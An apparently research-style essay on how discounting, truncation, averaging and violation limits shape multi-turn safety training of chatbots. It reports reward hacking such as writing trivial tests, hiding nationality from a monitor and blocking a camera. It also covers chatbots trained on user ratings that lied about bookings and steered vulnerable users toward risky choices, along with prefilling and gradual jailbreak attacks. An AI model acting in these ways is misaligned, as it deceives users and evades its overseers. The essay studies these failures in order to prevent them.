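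Training conversations can be much shorter than the ones a model handles later. MTSA's attacker had at most five turns. *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (2025) trained a tool-using model on only the first of the user's requests, with up to 10 turns, and then tested it on all of them, with up to 60 turns.

*Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for reinforcement learning, distinguishes two ways for an episode to stop. *Termination* means the task is over and no more reward is possible. *Truncation* means the task could have continued but time ran out. If a racing episode terminates after a fixed number of laps, the agent should optimise for exactly that number. If the episode is only truncated at that point, the agent should drive as if the race went on.

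The usual correction for truncation is to add a prediction of the remaining return. If training cuts the conversation off after turn $m$, the undiscounted return from turn $t$ becomes

$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_m + V(s_{m+1})$$

where $V$ is the critic's prediction. If the conversation really ended at turn $m$, the last term is zero. In the running example with a cut after turn 5, a good critic would predict −8 at that point, because four more rewards and a harm of 12 are still to come. Going along is then worth 4 − 8 = −4, as it would be without the cut.

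This is easy to get wrong in code. Training software often stores episodes one after another, and *rl-triton* (2026), a software library for computing such returns, warns that the state stored after a truncated episode belongs to the next episode. The program therefore has to supply the prediction separately. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) found that an agent trained in a small gridworld without this prediction failed to learn the best policy for a task with no time limit.

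The correction is harder to apply to conversations than to gridworlds. A gridworld agent can reach the same square early in one episode and late in another, so the critic gets data on what happens after that square. But the state of a conversation includes its whole history, so a turn-6 state can only occur at turn 6. If every training conversation starts at turn 1 and stops at turn 5, the critic gets no data on later turns.

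Without a discount, the critic's predictions only have to satisfy $V(s_t) = r_t + V(s_{t+1})$ on average. Adding 100 points to every prediction leaves this equation true, though it would not at γ = 0.9, so the equation alone can't determine the level of the predictions. Some training conversations therefore have to run to their real end. A designer could let one conversation in ten do so, or start some rollouts from stored transcripts of long conversations. Methods without a critic, such as group relative policy optimization, have no prediction to add when a conversation is cut short, so they need longer rollouts or a judge that can estimate the risk in an unfinished conversation.

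### The noise in a long sum

Longer conversations make the return noisier. Suppose the turn rewards vary independently, each with variance σ². Over $T$ turns, the variances of the plain and the discounted sums are

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} r_{t+k}\Big) = T\sigma^2, \qquad \mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k}\Big) = \sigma^2\,\frac{1-\gamma^{2T}}{1-\gamma^2} \;<\; \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\gamma^2}$$

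The variance of the plain sum grows with every turn, while the variance of the discounted sum stays below a fixed limit. With σ² = 1, the numbers are:

| γ | Variance over 50 turns | Limit for any length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | none |
| 0.99 | 31.9 | 50.3 |
| 0.95 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Suppose 50 turns remain and we want to find out whether one reply leads to a return one point higher than another. For the difference to be twice its standard error, we need about 400 rollouts of each reply at γ = 1, but only 42 at γ = 0.9.

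This comparison favors the discount because it assumes the extra point arrives immediately. If the point arrives at the last of the 50 turns, γ = 0.9 shrinks it to 0.006 of a point, and detecting it takes about 1.3 million rollouts, compared with 400 without a discount. Under these assumptions, γ = 0.9 makes an effect easier to detect if it comes within 10 turns and harder if it comes later. For γ = 0.99, the cutoff is about 22 turns. A discount therefore doesn't help with noise when the aim is to learn from late harms, because it shrinks the signal more than the noise.

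Rewards within a conversation probably aren't independent, since a user who is pleased at one turn tends to be pleased at the next. If every pair of turns had a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the plain 50-turn sum would be 295 instead of 50. A good critic can remove the predictable part of this variance.

Another option is a single yes-or-no verdict on the finished conversation. Its variance can't exceed 0.25, however long the conversation is. But a verdict doesn't show which reply was responsible, and a plain sum isn't much better at this. The algebra in TRACE, where Li and colleagues weight the tokens of a safe response by their returns, shows the problem in miniature:

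$$G_j - G_{j+1} = r_j - (1-\gamma_{\text{token}})\,G_{j+1}$$

Without a discount, the right-hand side is $r_j$. A token then has a higher return than the one after it whenever its own score is positive, no matter how much larger the next score is. If "I" scores 0.1 and "cannot" scores 4, "I" still has the higher return. Summed turn scores behave the same way, so the algorithm needs a good baseline at every turn to estimate what each reply contributed.

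Ma and colleagues came closest to testing this directly for safety. Their method normally trains only the final reply. When they instead spread the outcome reward across all the turns, Llama-3.1-8B became less safe, and its refusals of harmless requests fell to the lowest level in that set of tests. They conclude that spreading the reward pushes the model towards complying with everything.

This counts against giving every reply the same credit, but the test was unfavourable to early replies. The main reason to credit them is that they can change what happens later, but Ma and colleagues replay scripted attacks, so a clarifying question at turn 2 can't change what the user writes at turn 3.

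### Paying for length

A plain sum also depends on the number of turns. If every pleasant reply earns a point, a task that takes 5 turns earns 5 points, and the same task stretched to 20 turns earns 20. With γ = 0.9, the totals would be 4.1 and 8.8, and no conversation could earn more than 10. Without the discount, there is no such limit. If all the turn scores are negative, the assistant does best by ending the conversation as soon as it can, for example by being so unhelpful that the user leaves.

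The sign of this incentive can depend on something as trivial as the judge's scale. Adding a constant $c$ to every turn score changes the total by $cT$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t + c) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t + cT$$

Adding the same constant to every reply's score doesn't change which replies are best when conversations have a fixed length, but it can reverse the ranking when length varies. Suppose a judge gives each reply 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ten turns then earn 8 points and five turns earn 4, so the longer conversation scores higher. If the designer shifts the scale to run from −1 to 0, each reply scores −0.2. Ten turns then total −2 and five turns total −1, so the shorter conversation scores higher.

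Conversation length can also change the outcome of the running example. The ordinary reward for competent replies cancels out only if both paths last ten turns, but some users may leave if the assistant asks what their project is for. If the ordinary reward is 1 point a turn, the assistant loses 8 points when a user leaves after turn 2. Asking is then worth $-8q$ on average, where $q$ is the share of users who leave. Going along is still worth −4, so if more than half of the users leave, the assistant learns to go along, even without a discount.

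*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a small puzzle in which an agent learns to keep an episode going. The agent gets a point for each block it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a block going in. An agent trained with a long enough horizon learns to push a block in front of the camera, which lets it score with both blocks. The step penalty is meant to encourage speed, but a second point offsets the penalty for up to 100 extra steps.

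A designer can reduce the incentive by rewarding the finished task once instead of rewarding every turn. A penalty per turn also works, but it penalizes clarifying questions too, which the running example needs.

Some algorithms make each turn's correction depend on the number of turns, even when the objective has no discount. The version of group relative policy optimization in *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* divides each task's contribution to the update by its number of turns. If this method were applied to conversations, each reply in a 30-turn conversation would receive a third of the correction that the same bad final score would give each reply in a 10-turn one. Training would therefore correct each reply less when a conversation escalates slowly.

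### When the outcome is already settled

Even an undiscounted score may give late positions no training signal. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) proves this for the tokens of a single response. The result concerns standard safety training, where one undiscounted harm score covers the complete response.

The proof tracks how $h_t$, the expected harm given the first $t$ tokens, changes as the model writes. Before the response starts, the expected harm might be 0.3. If the model opens with "Sure", it might jump to 0.9, and a few words later it might reach 1 and stay there. The final harm equals the initial expected harm plus the sum of these changes.

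Now consider how the choice of token $t$ relates to each change. Earlier changes have already happened, so they can't depend on it. Later changes average out to zero whichever token the model picks, because $h_t$ already takes the possible continuations into account. (A sequence with this property is called a martingale.) Only the change at position $t$ itself is left, which gives

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}] = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}\Big[ \mathrm{Cov}\big( h_t,\; \nabla \ln \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \big) \Big]$$

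where $y_t$ is token $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. If the harm is settled after token $k$, then $h_t$ is the same for every token the model might write next. A quantity that doesn't vary has no covariance with anything, so all later positions contribute zero.

This would explain why safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. It would also explain why prefilling attacks work. In these attacks, someone supplies the opening words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue, and the model has had no training signal for recovering from that point.

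"Settled" is a strong condition. If the model would stop itself 1% of the time after a bad start, and stopping would prevent the harm, the outcome is still open and some signal remains. But the signal is weak when the model rarely stops. Young shows that the gradient is at most proportional to the square root of the variance in harm that the token explains, which is about 0.1 for a 1% chance of stopping and 0.5 for an even chance.

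The paper is purely theoretical, but Ma and colleagues found a pattern that fits it. Training changed their model's token probabilities mainly in the assessment before its decision to comply or refuse, and the effect faded afterwards. This is weak support, since they designed the format so that the decision would determine the reply.

Young proposes to add a *recovery penalty*. During training, the model also receives partial responses that have already gone wrong, and at each position it pays a penalty if it doesn't turn back towards safety. The penalty is

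$$\mu \sum_{t} \gamma^{\,t-1} \big( 1 - P(\text{recovery token at } t) \big)$$

where recovery tokens are ones that typically begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", and $\mu$ is the strength of the penalty. Here the discount factor γ counts from the start of the response, so it determines how deep into a bad response the penalty still has force. For positions after the harm is settled, the best trade-off between this penalty and staying close to the original model has an exact solution:

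$$P(\text{recovery at } t) = \sigma\big( \operatorname{logit}(p_0) + \mu\,\gamma^{\,t-1} \big)$$

In this formula, $p_0$ is the original model's probability of recovering, $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and $\sigma$ is its inverse, which turns log-odds back into a probability. The penalty adds $\mu\gamma^{t-1}$ to the log-odds of recovery. With $p_0 = 0.01$ and $\mu = 5$, the original model's log-odds are −4.6. At γ = 1 they rise to 0.4 at every turn, a probability of 0.60.

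| Position | γ = 1 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

At γ = 0.9, the probability at position 20 is barely double what it was without the penalty. An attacker who supplies 20 tokens instead of one would avoid most of the protection. Raising $\mu$ to 37 would bring the probability at position 20 back to 0.60, but the model would then recover almost every time at position 1.

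Setting γ = 1 forces the model to move further from its original behavior, so it may lose some fluency or knowledge. With the numbers above, the divergence from the original model over 20 positions is about 42 nats at γ = 1 and about 7 at γ = 0.9. Without a discount, the divergence keeps growing with the length of the response. Young also notes that breaking off mid-answer may sometimes be worse than finishing and adding context.

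The theorem covers only single responses, and Young says conversations would need a separate theory of how credit passes between turns. But the same reasoning plausibly extends to conversations. In the running example, the harm is already determined once the assistant goes along at turn 2, so the assistant can't learn anything useful about how to act at turns 3 to 9 from the penalty at turn 10.

In a real conversation, an assistant that has already gone too far could often still limit the damage. By analogy with the recovery penalty, a safety team could start some rollouts from that point and reward the assistant for stopping. If this inference is right, discounting that reward by turn number would leave late turns almost untrained, as in the last column of the table.

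### Longer horizons and influence over the user

An undiscounted return credits a reply with everything that follows it, including the user's later reactions. If those reactions are part of the reward, the model can gain reward by influencing the user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on the undiscounted sum of simulated users' ratings over a conversation. In each round, they trained the model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones.

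The experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, and harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. In one setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another, users asked whether to do something risky, such as a transplant patient who was thinking of skipping a dose of medication. The simulated users who took the risk had a good experience and gave higher ratings, so the model learned to leave out the dangers and encourage users to go ahead.

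In the transplant case, the horizon is both too long and too short. It is long enough for the model to be rewarded for the user's good mood at the next turn. But the likely harm, damage to the new organ, comes after the conversation ends, so it gets no weight even when γ = 1.

Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to identify them from their background information and gave them harmful advice while treating everyone else properly. The behavior is therefore hard to find by testing average users, and standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change.

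The obvious countermeasures didn't work well either. In the therapy setting, harmful behavior persisted even when safety examples made up to 75% of the training data. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations helped more, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of making them.

It is less clear how much of this is due to the horizon. Two of the four settings had one-turn conversations, so the flattery the model learned there would also appear at γ = 0. The other two had only two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to 10 steps and found no significant increase in harmful behavior compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better algorithms to make longer horizons more dangerous. That is plausible, but their experiments are stronger evidence against using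 ratings the model can game than against long horizons.

### Shortening the horizon on purpose

Farquhar and colleagues provide better evidence about the horizon, because they varied it while keeping the scores the same. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), goes in the opposite direction from γ = 1. It trains each step only on its own score, which amounts to γ = 0, but the score includes an overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be later:

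$$\text{score}_t = r^{I}_t + r^{A}_t$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer considers sensible. It has no incentive to set up a later reward in a way that the overseer doesn't understand.

In the first experiment with MONA, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. Its measured reward was high, but the code did badly on proper tests the model hadn't seen. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better.

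In the second test, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. With MONA, its decisions were about as accurate as they could be without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality had no effect.

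Farquhar and colleagues tried intermediate horizons in the block-pushing puzzle, using a hard limit on the number of future steps that count instead of a discount. A fully short-sighted agent didn't block the camera, and blocking became more likely as the horizon grew. But when the overseer's approval was less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all.

The drawback is that the model can't learn good strategies its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake. They published the method in January 2025 as preparation for models whose plans people can no longer evaluate, and didn't recommend it for the systems of the time.

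The tests may also make the method look stronger than it is. In the AXRP podcast episode *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, host Daniel Filan points out that trivial tests are still correct, so a judge that scored only correctness would not mark them down. Lindner, one of the researchers, replies that their judge probably also somewhat preferred thorough tests, as a person would, and that they didn't try a judge without that preference. If so, MONA depends on bad preparations looking at least slightly worse to the overseer than good ones.

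In the running example, going along at turn 2 earns 1 point immediately, and the overseer can foresee 7 more. The assistant learns to ask only if the overseer also expects more than 8 points of harm. If the overseer doesn't foresee the harm, MONA fails in the same way as scoring each reply alone, whereas an assistant trained on an undiscounted sum would learn from the harm itself.

Playing out the rest of the conversation, as MTSA does, can supply the missing foresight because the outcomes reveal harms that nobody predicted. But training on those outcomes can also reward tricks that nobody noticed. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on such rollouts in the loan test, using a frozen copy of the model for the second step, the hidden signalling came back.

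The right horizon therefore depends on how easily the model can influence the score. User ratings are easy to influence, so a long horizon gives the model more ways to manipulate them, though even a short one wouldn't stop flattery within a single reply. An independent judge of harm is harder to influence, so the argument for counting late turns in full is much stronger. A designer who uses both kinds of score could give them different horizons.

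## Averaging reward and harm over turns

An undiscounted sum can reward a model for making conversations longer, because every pleasant turn adds to the total. Dividing the total by the number of turns gives the *average reward*, the long-run reward per turn. This removes the incentive, and a harm still counts the same at turn 30 as at turn 2. However, averaging has a weakness for safety, because extra harmless turns reduce a harm's effect on the average.

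### From an endless process to a stream of conversations

Average reward comes from the study of tasks that never end, such as routing internet packets or controlling the temperature of a data centre. For a policy π, it is

$$\bar r(\pi) = \lim_{N \to \infty} \frac{1}{N}\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[ \sum_{t=1}^{N} r_t \Big]$$

Conversations end, and the usual way to fit a finished episode into an endless process is to add a final state in which every reward is zero forever. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) point out in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* that every policy then has an average reward of zero, because a finite total divided by $N$ approaches zero as $N$ grows. They suggest instead resetting the process to the start of another episode when one ends.

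For a chatbot, this gives a stream of conversations with one user after another. The reward per turn is the total reward of all the conversations divided by their total length, and in the long run this becomes

$$\bar r(\pi) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{total reward per conversation}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{turns per conversation}]}$$

if the reset itself takes no time. In the running example, going along earns −4 points over ten turns, or −0.4 per turn, and asking earns 0. The assistant learns to ask.

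The reset also satisfies an assumption behind most results about average reward, that a policy spends a fixed share of its time in each state in the long run. States can recur in a stream because every new conversation starts again at turn 1. Without the reset, a single endless conversation would never return to the same state, because its history keeps growing.

Dewanto and Gallagher compared the two set-ups on two small episodic tasks. Learning from the average with resets reached the same performance as learning from the total, but faster. They conclude that both lead to the same optimal policy, but this isn't true in general if the policy can change how long an episode lasts. For example, a conversation that earns 8 points in ten turns has a higher total than one that earns 5 points in five turns, but a lower average.

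### A price on every turn

In an endless stream, the undiscounted total after a reply can be infinite, so an algorithm can't use it to compare two replies. It can compare how far the later rewards are above or below the average. The *differential value* of a reply is

$$\bar Q(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[ \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \big( r_{t+k} - \bar r(\pi) \big) \;\Big|\; s_t, a_t \Big]$$

and $\bar V(s_t)$ is the same quantity when the policy chooses the reply. Their difference, $\bar Q - \bar V$, takes the place of the discounted advantage in the training update. Subtracting the average stops the sum from growing without limit, which is the job a discount would otherwise do.

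Suppose the assistant in the running example currently always goes along, so its average is −0.4 per turn. If it goes along at turn 2, the next eight turns are each 1.4 points above the average and turn 10 is 11.6 points below it, for a total of −0.4. If it asks, all nine turns are 0.4 above the average, for a total of 3.6. Both paths then lead to a new conversation, so everything after turn 10 cancels. Asking is 4 points better, as it is with the undiscounted sum.

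The two objectives differ when conversations vary in length, because averaging compares each turn's reward with the average. If the average is 0.8, adding a turn to a conversation helps only if that turn earns more than 0.8. Shifting the judge's scale moves every reward and the average by the same amount, so, unlike with the plain sum, it doesn't matter whether scores run from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 0.

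Averaging also helps if users may leave when the assistant asks what their project is for. With an ordinary reward of 1 point a turn, going along earns 6 points over ten turns, or 0.6 per turn. Asking earns 1 point per turn whether or not the user stays, so the assistant learns to ask. With the plain sum, it learned to go along if more than half of the users would leave. But averaging treats a lost user as replaced by the next one, which may not suit a company that wants to keep its users.

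### The argument against discounting in endless tasks

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) argues that average reward is the right objective for endless tasks when the policy is a neural network or another approximation. Under the usual definition, a policy is optimal for a given discount factor if no other policy has a higher discounted value in any state. A policy stored as a table, with a separate entry for each state, can always achieve this. A limited network may not, because improving its choices in one state can make them worse in another. Two such policies may each be better in different states, and the definition doesn't rank them.

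Ranking policies requires a single number for each policy, and therefore a weight for each state. Naik and colleagues prefer to weight each state by $d_\pi(s)$, the share of time the policy spends there, rather than put all the weight on the starting states, which an agent in an endless task may never see again. With these weights, the discounted value is proportional to the average reward.

To derive this, start from the fact that the discounted value of a state is its expected reward plus γ times the value of the next state:

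$$V_\gamma(s) = r_\pi(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s' \mid s)\, V_\gamma(s')$$

Here $P_\pi(s' \mid s)$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under the policy. Now average both sides using the weights $d_\pi$. The average of the rewards is $\bar r(\pi)$. If the current state follows $d_\pi$, so does the next one, so the average value of the next state equals the average value of the current state. Calling this average $X$, we get $X = \bar r(\pi) + \gamma X$, and therefore

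$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\, V_\gamma(s) = \frac{\bar r(\pi)}{1-\gamma}$$

A reward has weight 1 at its own turn, γ at the turn before, γ² at the turn before that, and so on. These weights add up to 1/(1−γ) for every reward, early or late. In a stream of conversations, this holds only if discounting continues back across the resets between conversations. At γ = 0.9, a harm at turn 10 has a total weight of 10, of which only 6.5 comes from turns in the same conversation and the rest from earlier conversations with other users.

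With these weights, therefore, the discount factor has no effect on which policy is best. Ordinary discounted training can still fail to maximise average reward. At γ = 0.9, it teaches the assistant to go along, because the discounted return at turn 2 is slightly positive. But going along also leads to turns 3 to 10, where all the returns are negative. The weighted average includes this effect, while an algorithm that compares replies in one state at a time leaves it out.

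The gradient shows what is missing. As Dewanto and Gallagher explain, the exact gradient of the average reward has two parts for any γ below 1:

$$\nabla \bar r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[ Q_\gamma(s,a)\, \nabla \ln \pi(a \mid s) \big] + (1-\gamma)\, \mathbb{E}\big[ V_\gamma(s)\, \nabla \ln d_\pi(s) \big]$$

where the averages are over the states and replies that occur under the policy. The first part is the familiar discounted update. The second accounts for how a change in the policy changes the states it reaches, and algorithms usually leave it out because it is hard to compute. It disappears as γ approaches 1.

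Naik and colleagues' argument only partly applies to chatbots. A chatbot is a neural network, but each of its conversations starts at turn 1, so the return from that turn already gives a single number for ranking policies. The researchers themselves consider the sum of rewards over an episode the natural objective for episodic tasks. They add that tasks with extremely long episodes are "episodic in name only", which might describe an agent that works on one project for weeks. For ordinary conversations, their argument gives no reason to prefer the average to the undiscounted sum.

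### Policies with the same average

Dewanto and Gallagher also favour average reward, but they describe the advantages of discounting. It makes estimation more stable, because applying the same exact update to any two sets of value estimates shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its previous size. It also reduces variance. Finally, it can distinguish between policies with the same average, which matters because the average is unaffected by anything that happens only a finite number of times.

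For γ close to 1, the discounted value splits into

$$V_\gamma(s) = \frac{\bar r(\pi)}{1-\gamma} + \bar V(s) + e(s,\gamma)$$

where the last term goes to zero as γ approaches 1. The first term grows without limit, so the policy with the highest average wins. If several policies tie, the differential value decides between them, and the winner is *bias-optimal*. A *Blackwell-optimal* policy meets a stricter standard. It has the highest discounted value in every state for all discount factors between some critical value and 1.

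If we model the end of a conversation as a permanent state with zero reward, both choices in the running example have an average reward of 0. Their differential values are their total rewards, −4 for going along and 0 for asking, so asking is bias-optimal. In this set-up, bias optimality is the same criterion as the undiscounted sum. Asking is also Blackwell-optimal, and the critical discount factor is 0.918, the value at which the choice flipped earlier.

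A designer who knew the critical value could keep the benefits of a discount without training the wrong policy. But Dewanto and Gallagher found that the critical value changed with the size of the task, even within one family of tasks. In one small grid-navigation task, it was about 0.83. Lower discount factors led to worse policies, and higher ones slowed learning. For conversations, the critical value also rises with the delay before the harm.

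### How length dilutes a harm

If we average cost in the same way as reward, the timing of a harm doesn't matter but the length of the conversation does. Here is the 12-point harm from the running example in conversations of different lengths:

| Turns in the conversation | Cost per turn | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 12 |
| 24 | 0.5 | 12 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 12 |

Suppose the safety limit is an average harm of 0.5 per turn. An assistant that goes along with the user's request exceeds this limit in a ten-turn conversation, but can meet it by adding 14 harmless turns, perhaps by offering summaries and asking follow-up questions. The extra turns don't reduce the harm to the people on the user's list.

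The differential cost shows how training would encourage padding. When the average cost is 0.5, a turn with no cost is 0.5 below the average and earns that much credit. A model trained to reduce its average cost can earn these credits by padding, which may well be easier than learning to recognise an ambiguous project.

The padding can also come from other conversations. In a stream, a harmful ten-turn conversation and a harmless 14-turn conversation with another user also average 0.5 per turn. A chatbot could therefore start to meet its limit because more people were using it for long chats about cooking, even though it handled dangerous requests the same way as before.

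Averaging harm over turns understates the harm of gradual jailbreaks, because most of their messages look harmless. In the TRACE experiments, X-Teaming attacks used conversations of about 70 turns. If one of these conversations ended in a single 12-point harm and the other turns caused none, the average harm would be about 0.17 points per turn.

The problem is worse still when the process never resets. A personal assistant might keep one conversation going indefinitely and cause a thousand harms of 12 points each before it stops causing any. Its long-run average harm would be zero, because 12,000 divided by the number of turns approaches zero as the conversation continues. Even a limit of zero on average harm would permit this. Bias optimality would count the 12,000 points, but only to break ties between policies with equal average reward, so any lasting gain in average reward, however small,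 would outweigh them.

### Averaging per turn or per conversation

A designer can avoid the dilution by dividing the total cost by the number of conversations instead of the number of turns. The result is the expected total cost per conversation, which is the undiscounted sum again. The harm then counts as 12 in every row of the table, so padding a conversation with extra turns doesn't reduce it.

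If all conversations have the same length, averaging per turn and averaging per conversation rank policies identically, because the two averages differ only by a constant factor. The rankings can differ when the policy affects conversation length.

The stream average is easy to confuse with the average of per-conversation averages. Suppose a two-turn conversation has a cost of 2 and an 18-turn conversation has a cost of 0. The stream average is 2/20 = 0.1 per turn, but averaging within each conversation first and then across conversations gives (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. The second method gives a harm less weight if it occurs in a longer conversation, so it discounts the harms that gradual escalation causes. A reported "average cost per turn" could be either of these, so it is worth checking which one was used.

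A designer could treat reward and harm differently, maximising reward per turn to discourage empty chat while limiting total harm per conversation so that adding harmless turns doesn't offset harmful ones. Users could still spread a harmful project over several conversations, since 12 points of harm split evenly over three conversations is only 4 in each. And because the limit applies to the average across conversations, many safe conversations can offset a very harmful one. Limits on the worst conversations address this second problem.

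### What the algorithms guarantee

A limit on discounted harm may not keep average harm under the same limit. If violations start late enough and then occur on every turn, they add little to the discounted total but bring the long-run average to one violation per turn.

Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2023), in *ACPO*, developed an algorithm for average-cost limits that works with neural networks. Each update looks for the policy with the highest expected differential advantage, while keeping the predicted average cost within the limit and the new policy close to the old one. The prediction uses states that the old policy visited, so it can be wrong. The researchers prove that after an ideal update

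$$\text{average cost} \;\le\; \text{limit} + \nu\, \sqrt{2\,(\delta + v^2)}$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted change in the policy and $v$ is the amount by which the old policy exceeded the limit. The factor $\nu$ grows with the largest expected cost advantage in any state, and with how slowly the process forgets where it started. This limits how far a new policy can overshoot, but doesn't guarantee that it respects the limit.

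Agnihotri and colleagues tested the method on simulated control tasks, with five runs each. In one task, it earned 52.5% more average reward than constrained policy optimization, a discounted method run with γ = 0.999, with no more violations. It exceeded the limit more often in the two most complex tasks than in the simpler ones.

Theorists study how much reward a learning algorithm loses over $N$ steps compared with the best policy that respects the limit, and how far it exceeds the limit in total. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective*, Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai (2024) present a method for neural networks in which both totals grow roughly as $N^{4/5}$. The average excess per step then shrinks roughly as $N^{-1/5}$, so halving it takes about 32 times as many steps. For problems with few states, they describe methods with no total violation and a reward loss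 that grows only as $\sqrt{N}$.

These results assume that the process can reach every state under every policy. With a weaker assumption, *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) obtained $N^{2/3}$ for both totals, in a model where rewards and transitions are linear in known features. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) improved this to $\sqrt{N}$ for problems with few states. In a small test over 32,000 steps, its algorithm's total violation grew more slowly than the number of steps, while two of the older algorithms exceeded the limit at a constant rate.

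The total violation in these guarantees is a signed sum, so safe steps cancel harmful ones. The algorithm from Yu, Bae and Lee keeps a running tally of cost above or below the limit. The penalty for a harmful step depends on this tally, and there is no penalty while the tally is zero or negative. In the running example, with a limit of 0.5 per turn, 23 harmless turns would bring the tally to −11.5. A 12-point harm at turn 24 would then bring it back to exactly zero, without any penalty. This is correct for an average-cost limit, but it would let a chatbot offset a large harm with earlier harmless turns.

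The guarantees are also of little use for systems as large as a chatbot. The bounds from Yu, Bae and Lee grow with the square of the number of states, and conversations have an enormous number of states. A related problem is that standard error bounds for discounted methods become infinite as γ approaches 1, even after conversion to reward per step. Murthy, Moharrami and Srikant (2023) solved this in *Performance Bounds for Policy-Based Average Reward Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* with a bound that stays finite. However, their bound divides the errors by the smallest share of time that any policy spends in any state, which is practically zero when the state is a particular ten-turn conversation.

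### Use in language models

No one appears to have published work that trains a language model on conversations with average reward as the objective. Agnihotri and colleagues mention safety-constrained fine-tuning of language models as a possible use but didn't try it. Recent multi-turn training mostly sums rewards instead. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) defines its objective with a discount factor γ below 1, while *EPO* (2025), which trains agents on text-based household and science tasks, sets γ to 1.

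The closest evidence on dilution comes from training on single answers, where some algorithms spread the penalty for a wrong answer over its tokens. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that this lowers the penalty per token in longer answers and so encourages longer wrong answers. The measured effect can be small. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers to school maths problems grew from 281 to 295 tokens under group relative policy optimization, while correct answers stayed at about 212. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) also considers the bias minor for this algorithm, because the effects of correct and wrong answers roughly balance. *Cliff* (2026) disputes that there is a built-in bias, and finds that the algorithm lengthens answers only when correct ones are already longer than wrong ones.

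These studies concern how an algorithm weights its updates, which is different from choosing average reward as the objective. They also look at tokens in wrong answers rather than turns in harmful conversations. A more direct test would train a chatbot under a limit on average harm per turn and check whether its harmful conversations become longer.

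## Limits on any violation, the worst turn and the worst conversations

A limit on average harm lets harmless turns offset harmful ones if the average is per turn, or safe conversations offset disastrous ones if it is per conversation. A designer can avoid this by measuring harm separately from reward and in a way that good behavior elsewhere can't cancel. Possible measures include whether any turn was harmful, how bad the worst turn was, and how bad the worst conversations were.

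### Whether any turn violates

The simplest of these measures ignores how often and how badly the assistant fails, and asks only whether it fails at all:

$$P_{\text{any}}(\pi) = P_\pi\big(\, c_t > 0 \text{ for some } t \le T \,\big)$$

The designer then maximises reward while keeping this probability below a limit such as 1%.

An ordinary sum of costs doesn't give this probability, because a conversation with three violations would count three times. The usual trick is to add a flag to the state, which starts at 0 and switches to 1 at the first violation:

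$$f_{t+1} = \max\big(f_t,\; \mathbf{1}[c_t > 0]\big), \qquad k_t = f_{t+1} - f_t$$

The new cost $k_t$ is 1 at the first violation and 0 at every other turn. Its undiscounted sum is 1 if the conversation contains a violation and 0 otherwise, so the average over conversations is $P_{\text{any}}$, the probability of at least one violation. Any algorithm that can limit an expected sum can therefore limit $P_{\text{any}}$. The critic needs the flag because the cost of a violation depends on whether it is the first.

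In the running example, going along always ends in harm, so under a 1% limit the assistant can go along in at most 1% of conversations and has to ask in the rest. Suppose instead that only one user in ten has bad intentions and the harm is 120 points. The average harm is still 12, but going along now has a $P_{\text{any}}$ of only 10%. A 10% limit would let the assistant go along every time, however large the harm was.

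The main weakness of a limit on any violation is that it counts all violations the same. Further violations after the first also add no penalty, so the objective gives the assistant no reason to stop. A designer could fix both problems by adding a limit on total cost.

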